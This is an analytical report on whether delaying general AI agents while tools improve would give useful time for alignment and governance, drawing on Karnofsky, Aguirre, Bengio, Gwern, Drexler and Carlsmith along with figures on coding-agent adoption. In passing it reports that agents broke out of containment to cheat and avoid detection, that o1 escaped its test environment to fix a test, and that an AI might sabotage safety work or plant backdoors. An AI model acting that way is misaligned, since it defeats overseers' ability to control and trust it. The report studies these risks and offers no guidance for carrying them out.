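# Whether Delaying AI Agents Buys Useful Time for Alignment and Governance

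## The argument for holding back AI agents

Deferring agency means delaying the development or release of capable general AI agents while other AI work continues. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Tool AI answers questions, makes predictions or analyses information on request, but people choose and carry out any actions. Supporters of deferral want time to work on alignment and to build institutions that can govern agents when they arrive. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Supporters expect tool AI to do much of the work on both tasks.

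The window is the time that a deferral adds before capable general agents arrive. If a deferral moves their arrival from 2028 to 2031, the window is three years. A tool period is a time when the strongest AI in use is tool AI, whether by choice or because agents do not yet work. A tool period therefore creates no window if engineers spend all of it trying and failing to build agents.

The case for delaying AI agents rests on how agents already in use behave. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, examines incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He hypothesises that this behaviour comes from training. Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, and then reward it for results. Staying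 in operation and gaining control over its surroundings help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding reward may learn to do both even if no one asked it to. Bengio thinks the behaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles of training.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

The idea of a powerful AI that only advises is much older than these incidents. Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to make a future superhuman AI safe by giving it a "Friendly" goal. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most capable people, with the most relevant experience, had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually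 fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky preferred AI systems that work as tools rather than agents. In his scheme, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver follows it or asks for another. Since nothing in a tool's instructions rewards getting the action carried out, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone.

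The essay already describes tools coming first and agents afterwards. Karnofsky thought a general AI in tool mode might help so much with designing safe goals that it would make earlier theory moot, and that researchers could use it to test a goal before giving it to an agent. But he did not call for delaying agents. He considered tool mode the default, since practically all software could run that way. When others objected that people would build agents anyway to win a race for power, he answered that the remedy was security against reckless builders.

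An early reply, *Tools versus agents*, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. Nobody would pick the first, but when the person choosing cannot see a plan's harm, leaving the decision to them adds much less protection than the Google Maps example suggests.

### A chatbot, a coding assistant and a car

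A chatbot that only answers questions passes Karnofsky's test, because a person has to carry out whatever it proposes, but it lacks the neutrality he expected of a tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a network trained purely to model human text is not goal-directed, but that developers usually make it so afterwards by tuning it on instructions and human ratings. This tuning is known to make chatbots flatter their users. A chatbot counts as tool AI because of what it can do, even though its training may have biased its answers.

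A coding assistant that runs its own tests is much harder to classify. When asked to fix a bug, it edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again until the tests pass. It is an AI agent by the definition above while that loop runs, because it takes many steps without anyone approving each one. Karnofsky might still have counted it as a tool. He allowed a tool some pre-determined, safe actions for collecting data, and running tests in a sealed-off copy of the code is a lot like collecting data. He was also willing to drop human review of particular steps once they had proved reliable.

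Whether a coding assistant counts as an agent is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on whether the assistant can act on live systems, how long it works between human checks, and how capable it is. Researchers measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a five-minute horizon is very different from one with a two-day horizon, even if both are sold under the same name. Because so much of AI research is programming, this is the borderline case with the most at stake. A delay that forbids coding assistants from working in a loop gives up a large share of the help that tools could offer, while a delay that permits it allows a short-range agent.

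The proposal to delay AI agents concerns *general* agents, so it does not cover self-driving cars. A self-driving car is an agent, since it steers and brakes towards a destination on its own, but Bengio and colleagues treat driving as agency within one domain. They think people might run such narrow systems safely if their capabilities are limited enough, though they caution that narrow systems could collude.

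### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would bar only AI systems that combine three properties, all at or above the level of top human experts. In *Keep the Future Human*, he lists these as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

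The essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, describes the AI that Aguirre would still allow. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) are more useful and riskier. Aguirre permits them, including smart, general "oracles" that only answer questions, but wants major efforts to manage them. His examples of Tool AI include advanced coding assistants and even competent agents, provided they are narrow and controllable. His category is wider than tool AI as defined in this report, and whether a coding assistant belongs in it depends on how well people can control the system.

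Aguirre sets a fairly demanding standard for control. People must make the key decisions, and wherever a system acts alone, its makers must estimate the probability of failure numerically and justify the estimate. He hopes some of that justification will come from formal verification, which is machine-checked proof that software has a stated property, such as that a person can shut it down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI tools that write proofs to extend it to much larger programs, so his plan uses AI tools to help build the safeguards that keep AI under human control.

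Deferring agency is narrower than a full pause on AI, which would stop developers from training more capable models of any kind. Under deferral, developers could still improve and sell tools, and narrow agents could still drive cars. Both policies are forms of capability restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for slowing or steering AI development for the sake of safety, but they rest on different arguments. The argument for deferral relies on help from better tools, which developers could not build under a full pause.

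Aguirre's own proposals fall somewhere between the two, because he also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and those caps would limit tools as well. His answer to whether society can manage tools is "maybe", and it covers only tools about as powerful as the leading systems of March 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was among his most advanced examples. The closer governments keep to that level, the less extra help they can expect during the window.

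He names no date for lifting the bar, but says humanity might build more powerful and more independent systems later, once it has the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. He grants that waiting would delay benefits such as cures for diseases by some years, but argues that people who rush could lose everything. That seems right as long as waiting does not itself add to the danger, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

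### Scientist AI, and its extension to agents

Where Aguirre proposes rules, Bengio and colleagues propose a different machine. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts: a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a probability. It weighs each theory by how well the theory fits the data and how short it is, then averages over all of them. In symbols, for theories $T$, data $D$, a question $X$ and an answer $Y$:

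$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally short, but only one predicts that a certain action will do harm. An ordinary network may learn either one. The Scientist AI should report a probability of harm between the two theories' predictions, which a safety check needs. The length penalty also discourages hidden agendas, because adding ten bits of hidden instructions to a theory makes its prior probability 1,024 times lower.

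Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), so removing any one of these should remove most of the risk of losing control. They try to remove goal-directedness and limit the system's affordances to reporting probabilities. The system also keeps no memory between queries.

The researchers say the non-agentic system could help scientists, act as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed action and blocks it above some threshold, and help people build smarter AI more safely. For the third use, they would ask it whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. They would rather not ask an untrusted agent, which might supply code with back doors that no reviewer would find. They want the answer because a safe agent may be necessary to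 defend humanity against a rogue one, so the non-agentic system is partly a step toward building agents.

A formal safety case followed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which adds two requirements for training. The first is to label nearly all text as something somebody said. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company made the statement, without settling whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026). The second is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. Under these and further assumptions, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that training has only a small probability of producing a predictor that would be dangerous even behind its guardrail.

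The theorem covers harm from goals hidden inside the predictor. It does not cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. The researchers also state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent.

Bengio now plans to build an agent from the predictor. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he conceded that the world is demanding and building agents, and described how his would work. A program would use the predictor to estimate the probability that an action would both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. The danger is that the action-chooser could find unsafe actions that the safety guardrail fails to catch. He proposes training both as one network, so that training never pushes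 the chooser hard in cases where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

Bengio plans to build the guardrail first. Companies could fit it to the agents they already run, which he said "will allow more time to develop the more ambitious version". The agentic version "might take more years than months" and would need training on the scale of the leading models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, could not afford that (Be Giant, 2026). *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported that Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero up to $300 million.

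This changes the purpose of the delay. In the 2025 paper, people consult a trustworthy non-agent while they find out whether a safe agent is possible at all. In the 2026 plan, agents are already at work, the guardrail makes them somewhat less dangerous, and the time gained goes to building one particular safer agent. Bengio still wants a narrower restriction, and has asked companies not to let untrusted AI design the next generation of AI. Companies would probably find that easier to accept than a ban on agents. But a guardrail that makes agents safe enough to sell also weakens the pressure to wait for something better. And if asking the predictor questions in a loop turns it into an agent, an inspector cannot tell from the model alone whether a tool period is still in force.

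### The six premises

These proposals differ on which AI systems to delay and what rules to apply, but they all rely on the same six premises to conclude that delay would provide useful time.

1. **Developers and governments can hold agents back while tools improve.** Without this there is no window, whatever else is true.
2. **Tools speed safety work at least as much as they speed the approach of danger.** The measure is the speedup factor: how many times faster a kind of work goes with AI help than without it. What counts here is the comparison between two speedup factors, and a large one for safety research proves little by itself.
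3. **The tools' help is correct often enough to rely on.** Ten times as many alignment results are no gain if people cannot tell the sound ones from the rest.
4. **Institutions can use the help in time.** Legislatures and regulators have to act on it, and so do the people who work on treaty verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement keep it.
5. **The window is long enough for what must be done.** That depends on the exit conditions, meaning what must be achieved before the deferral ends. Ten years of work at a speedup factor of four takes two and a half years, but only if every part of it speeds up equally.
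6. **The delay does not make the later arrival of agents worse.** The main worry is a capability overhang: ability already latent in models that would appear quickly once a restriction on using it is lifted.

Most of these premises can be partly true and still give some support for delay. A delay that is only partly observed still gives some time, and tools that are right most of the time still help where their output is easy to check. But if the second or sixth premise is far enough from true, the delay does net harm.

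Critics reject several of the argument's premises. Tools and agents can use the same underlying model, so any improvement in a tool's understanding of code or people also improves the agents that can be built from it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that customers will pay more for a system that does the work itself and that agents will also outperform tools. Critics therefore expect only careful developers to hold back, which would give the lead to the others. AI research is close to ideal for AI help because the experiments run on computers and return a score, while no one has a score for whether a superhuman system is aligned or a treaty will hold. Of the two feedback loops Carlsmith describes, the one in which AI speeds up AI development would therefore run faster than the one in which AI speeds up safety work. During a delay, alignment researchers would also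 lack the capable agents whose failures they most need to study. Chips and models would keep improving, so when the delay ended through defection or impatience, strong agents would arrive all at once in a society with no experience of weaker ones. Meanwhile, people would die of diseases that agents might have helped to cure.

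## Whether agents can be held back: the record from 2022 to 2026

The first premise is that developers and governments can hold agents back while tools improve. Nobody has yet tried this deliberately. The closest thing to a trial was the roughly two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the AI that most people used could only answer them. Two earlier forecasts, by the essayist Gwern Branwen and the engineer K. Eric Drexler, help explain why that period ended.

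### Two forecasts

Gwern's 2016 claim that customers would pay more for agents draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a person's review takes a fraction $h$ of the total time, and the machine's share of the work becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which stays below $1/h$ however large $s$ becomes. Gwern gives the case of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. No improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast, so the better the AI gets, the more the firm gains by removing the overseer.

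He also doubted that the overseer would stay useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argued that agents learn better. A system that can act can choose which data to study and which experiment to run, and can stop once it has the answer. For the same reason, clinical trials that are allowed to end early often need only a fraction of the patients. Gwern added a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

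In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a collection of services such as translating, driving or designing a spacecraft. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task. Drexler found the practical incentives for building general, self-modifying agents "surprisingly weak". Customers want the car driven or the theorem proved, and services could do this with parts that engineers can test separately and set to check one another. He also thought that general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary engineering.

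The two forecasts conflict less than they seem. Drexler's services include agents with limited jobs, so a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops fits his forecast about as well as it fits Gwern's. He saw little reason to build an open-ended agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the wider world. But he thought such agents would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build them and services good enough to develop AI would also make them easier to develop.

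### From chatbots to agents

People tried to turn language models into agents well before ChatGPT. A commenter on the forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* recalled that in June 2020 it took a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it run on its own. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins for using other services. That same spring, hobbyists ran AutoGPT, an open-source program that kept feeding GPT-4's output back to it as new instructions but usually got stuck.

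Another commenter took this as evidence against the forecast. They argued that chatbots were surprisingly intelligent for how little agency they had, and that, as far as they could tell, no alignment theorist had predicted the gap. The post's author replied that one failed public attempt was a poor reason to expect attempts to keep failing for long, and later events have supported that reply.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its model Claude read screenshots, move a cursor and type. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that filled in forms and placed orders through a web browser. In February Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and by May OpenAI and GitHub had coding agents too. Even the most sophisticated agents of 2025 mostly ran as a single conversation.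 Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) described systems of several agents that work on their own for hours.

Events in these years supported Gwern's economic argument. They gave less support at first to his argument about learning, because the early chatbots got most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text that no agent had chosen. Developers later trained the same models to learn by acting, using trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Drexler was right that most agents would sell as help with limited jobs. But a single general model now does many of those jobs, and developers turned it into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it some software tools and training it further. They did not need the conceptual breakthrough that he thought would be necessary, at least for agents of this kind.

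### How far agents have spread

Public code offers the best record of how quickly agents came into use, because anyone can count the changes developers save, which are called commits. A pull request is a proposal to merge a batch of commits into a project. The highest figure comes from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported.

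Other counts are much lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counts pull requests that name an agent as co-author in a million repositories of critical open-source software. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts commits that carry signs of AI authorship. Antipov's *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* (2026) reports a count by the software engineer Andrew Nesbitt, who looked for openly disclosed AI involvement in 5,682 of the repositories that the most other software depends on.

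| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests drafted by agents, GitHub | 17% (March 2026) | over 40% (September 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Pull requests with an agent as co-author, critical open-source software | 2% (October 2025) | 10% (May 2026) | AI World |
| Commits attributed to AI, open-source projects | 1.6% (December 2025) | 6.7% (March 2026) | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
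| Commits with disclosed AI involvement, most-depended-on repositories | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) | Antipov |

Much of the gap probably comes from what each count can detect and which projects it covers. Nesbitt's figure is a minimum because it misses every developer who used AI without mentioning it. Use was also very uneven in his sample. Only 687 of 3,533 active repositories had any sign of AI, and ten projects accounted for 40.8% of all the cases. By contrast, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects and had built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

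Nearly all the growth in Nesbitt's data came from commits labelled as AI-assisted, while the share listing an autonomous agent as the author barely changed. This seems to favour tools over agents, but Claude Code, which is an agent, accounts for 57% of the disclosed cases. A good deal of the "assistance" is therefore probably work that an agent did in a loop and a person then submitted.

For the first premise, the speed of adoption matters more than the exact share. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. Most of that adoption took place between March and October 2025, so governments had about eight months to decide what to do about these agents before they became common.

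Users also decide how much freedom to give agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median run stayed at around 45 seconds.

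Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. When customers' own software requested actions from Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's point about the slow overseer. These users gave up the approval step gradually, without a rival firm forcing them to, and Anthropic takes this shift as a sign of growing trust in the tool.

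Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made around 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average.

These studies offer supporters of deferral some encouragement. People still set most of the goals, and fewer than 1% of the actions in the autonomy study looked irreversible. Anthropic also concluded that users allow models less freedom than the models could handle, so habit and caution slow agents down a little even without a rule. But Anthropic sells Claude and used it to do the classifying. The study of decisions also excludes automated runs with no person in the conversation, which are a substantial share of use and the least supervised.

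### What governments did with the two years

Governments were active on AI policy during the chatbot years. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

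Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their dangers. Japan and others followed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and more duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses such a risk.

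None of this required anyone to decide whether to release agents. The safety institutes tested models with the companies' consent and could not block a release. The British and American institutes both examined the first widely available computer-using model, a version of Claude, before it came out in October 2024, but their governments had no legal power to delay it and no agreed standard for how much autonomy was too much.

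The Seoul promises let each company set its own limits, which mostly concerned dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A company could keep its promise and still sell an agent as soon as the agent worked. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and as one of several criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

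Timing was also a problem. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, while coding agents were spreading fastest. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, three days before OpenAI launched Operator. There was no treaty on advanced AI, so there were no treaty commitments for inspectors to verify.

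Two years was therefore enough to set up testing bodies and agree on declarations, but not for the one large law to take effect, even though work on it began a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Governments might have moved faster if they had focused on agents specifically. In 2023 most of the debate was about the size of models. That year's best-known open letter called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading laboratory did.

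### A wait that nobody chose

Developers spent those two years trying to build agents, so the wait gave alignment and governance no extra time. The record shows only how long a tool period lasts by default, and that length depends on the starting date. Computer use arrived 23 months after ChatGPT, but more than four years after June 2020, when outside developers first got access to GPT-3. This is also a single case, and it lasted as long as it did because of a technical difficulty that engineers have since largely overcome.

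An enforced wait would be harder to sustain in some ways and easier in others. A company asked to withhold a working agent would give up a lot of sales, so it would have far more reason to lobby or cheat than a company that had failed to build one in 2023 and had nothing to sell. But developers in 2023 feared that their rivals would release agents as soon as they could, and a law that bound all of them would remove much of that fear, at least within one country. Several company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, partly on these grounds, though they went on selling agents.

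Restricting agents has also become more disruptive over time. A ban on general agents in 2023 would have taken a working product away from almost nobody, but by late 2026 it would disrupt how people produce a large share of the world's software. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month on GitHub, six times the figure a year earlier. Anyone proposing deferral now has to explain which agents already in use would stop, or else defer only more capable ones.

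Gwern predicted that people would prefer agents where they were free to choose, and they did, but this leaves the first premise open. His essay also concedes that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though "the pressure will always be there". Nobody has measured how much of that pressure a serious rule could withstand.

### Commercial choice and competition

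Both sides largely agree on why companies built agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI, says companies build agents because doing so "makes business sense" and users want it. That explanation is encouraging for people who favour regulation, because a law can make building agents unprofitable.

The website's second explanation is that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone wants an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, agents are harder to regulate, because a rule about which products companies may sell would leave part of the problem in place. A deferral would also need to limit some kinds of training.

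The most direct case for limiting agents' autonomy appeared just as the first agents went on sale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it decides which functions to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it controls whether the program continues. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, beyond constraints set in advance. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose developing agents at the fifth level.

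Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product marketing and earlier research, and considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each increase in autonomy, partly because individually harmless actions can combine into something dangerous. Some benefits also grow, such as efficiency and help for people with disabilities, but they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would justify giving up human control, and recommend systems that keep some of it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

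This argument rests on concepts and examples, with no measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. Its definition is also hard to apply to coding agents. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of the scale, but a user who approves every command still has control, which seems to put it lower. The same program therefore changes level when the user switches on automatic approval. A regulator who adopted this line would have to police a setting on millions of private computers or make companies remove it. Removing it is feasible for products that a company controls, but would be much harder for open-source agents, because anyone can edit the code.

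Some evidence suggests that companies will hold back a particular ability when the harm is obvious. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had not released agents that make purchases on their own, for fear that one might drain a customer's bank account. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before it placed an order. This restraint was narrow, and it may not have lasted. In its study of autonomy a year later, Anthropic found a group of actions in which agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency for profit on their own, though it could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

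One objection is that this kind of restraint puts whoever practises it at a competitive disadvantage. Gwern expected people to differ in how much risk they would accept, so that some would choose agents and then outcompete the rest in markets and in war. But regulators can restrain companies that compete, as they do with drug companies, which would all like to sell sooner than they are allowed to. The difficulty particular to AI is that a government that restrains its own companies may fear that another country will not do the same.

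The physicist Max Tegmark addressed that fear in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He proposes that countries allow any AI tool that meets national safety standards but hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at human level, until its makers can show that they control it. He compares this to withholding a drug until regulators approve it. Countries adopted standards for drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and he expects them to do the same for AI. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks a race to uncontrollable AI has no winner because both sides lose everything if either one finishes. In his view, a government that understood this would hold back AGI whatever its rival did.

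Tegmark's conclusion follows if governments share his belief that nobody will be able to control AGI in time, but many of the people racing to build it disagree with that belief. His argument is also strongest near the end of the race, when AGI is close. The agents of 2025, and each slightly better version, benefited their users immediately and carried only a small chance of catastrophe. A government could therefore accept everything Tegmark says about AGI and still find no particular release worth blocking.

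Safety standards are supposed to solve this by setting the line in advance. Tegmark wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose failure rate must stay below 0.0001% per hour. No developer could have given such a figure for Operator or Claude Code, so a standard that strict would probably have stopped both if it had covered them. But Tegmark wants it for AGI, and wants to go "full steam ahead" with tools, which he defines as controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Most companies selling agents in 2025 would have said their products fit that definition.

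## How AI help for safety and for capabilities interact

Even if governments held agents back, the value of the delay would depend on the second premise, that AI tools speed up safety work at least as much as they speed up progress toward dangerous systems. The same models help with both, so safety researchers could work faster and still get less done before dangerous systems arrive than they would have without AI help.

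### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* compares two levels of AI capability. The capability frontier is the most capable AI a developer has built so far, and the safety range extends up to the most capable AI the developer could handle safely. If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, people may lose control of the AI.

AI can raise both levels. In the capabilities feedback loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then help build the next ones. In the safety feedback loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to do safety work, and the results let them handle more capable AI. Carlsmith defines safety work broadly to include learning to make AI safe, judging how dangerous a system will be, and becoming able to slow development down. He hopes the safety loop can either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

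AI systems already grade models' answers during training, label individual neurons in networks and read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith expects later systems to propose alignment ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results. He thinks giving up on this help in advance would be foolish, because developers will use AI to advance capabilities anyway. If the pace of human work limits alignment research but not capability research, the frontier will soon pass the safety range unless someone restrains it for a long time.

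Others doubt that AI can help enough with alignment. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticized) held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. On their view, a delay would have to last until that research succeeded, however good AI tools became.

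Carlsmith notes that restraint also has a drawback in his own model. If people stop advancing frontier AI, the safety loop stops getting better AI to work with, so it stalls too. Deferring agency is partly an attempt to avoid this, since AI tools would keep improving while the development of agents was delayed.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. Security and monitoring might block every route to disempowerment, or the AI might lack the kind of agency that taking over would require. Supporters of tool AI rely on this lack of agency. If tools continue to lack it as they improve, a tool could become much more capable than an agent before leaving the sweet spot.

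He suggests that if society can only manage a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot is a natural place to use it, because an earlier pause would get less help from AI and a later one would mean working with systems that could already take over. But he is unsure that restraint is limited, since early practice might make later restraint easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward dangerous systems while promising to stop at the last moment.

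By the time AI is capable enough to transform safety work, it may already be capable enough to take over, whatever precautions people have taken. Even if there is a gap between these two levels of capability, it may be too narrow. If AI makes capability research four times as fast, developers will cross a gap that would have taken two years at the old pace in six months.

Even a wide sweet spot could be unusable. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, or a system with its own goals may deliberately do safety work badly while doing capability work well. The skills needed for capability research may also arrive long before those needed for safety research, and companies may spend too little on safety during the sweet spot. A tool with no goals of its own would remove the worry about sabotage, but safety research skills could still arrive late and funding could still be too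 low.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Carlsmith had described the debate about AI for safety rather than AI for safety itself. He agreed that most objections he heard fell into the essay's main groups, but thought the grouping mostly reflected social dynamics among the people arguing and was only loosely connected to how future AI will behave. Carlsmith accepted that the essay risked relying too much on the existing discussion, and asked what substantive considerations it had missed.

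Wentworth's criticism is fair as a warning about the sweet spot, because nobody has found where it begins or ends. He also objected that each developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. He doubted that the frontier and the safety range are independent, or that most interventions would move only one of them. This doubt is important to the second premise, because tools improve the balance only if they can raise the safety range faster than the frontier.

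### A formula for the work done

A simple formula shows what is at stake. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $P$ be the capability progress left before danger, measured in years at the old pace. Let $c$ be the speedup factor for capability work and $s$ the speedup factor for safety work, and let $D$ be the years that a deferral adds. Developers with AI help get through $P$ in $P/c$ calendar years. Safety researchers have those years plus $D$, and work $s$ times as fast as before, so the safety work they finish is

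$$W = s\left(\frac{P}{c} + D\right) = \frac{s}{c}\,P + sD$$

in years of work at the old pace. The table uses $P = 4$.

| Case | $c$ | $s$ | $D$ | Calendar years available | Safety work done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal speedups | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety speeds up less | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Safety speeds up more | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
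| Equal speedups, with deferral | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety speeds up less, with deferral | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 5.2 |

Without a deferral, the amount of safety work completed depends only on the ratio $s/c$. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, safety researchers complete four years' worth in two years, the same amount they would have completed without AI. If it made both ten times as fast, they would still complete four years' worth, in about five months.

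With a deferral, the size of $s$ matters too, because each added year is worth $s$ years of work. Two extra years add four years of work when $s$ is 2 and twenty when $s$ is 10. This supports Carlsmith's preference for using restraint when AI is already very helpful. A deferral can also make up for a poor ratio. When $c$ is 2 and $s$ is only 1.3, the work done returns to four years' worth if

$$D = P\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{c}\right) \approx 1.1 \text{ years.}$$

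Deferral can therefore be useful even if tools help capabilities more than safety, because the term $sD$ is positive whatever the value of $c$. To show that deferral is useless, a critic would also have to show that faster capability work shortens $D$ or makes the end of the deferral more dangerous. The formula treats $D$ as fixed and ignores any capability overhang, which could well make the end more dangerous.

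It also treats $s$ as constant, though the rules of a deferral could lower $s$. If a ban on coding assistants that work in a loop cut $s$ from 2 to 1.3 for the two added years, the total would fall from 8 to 6.6.

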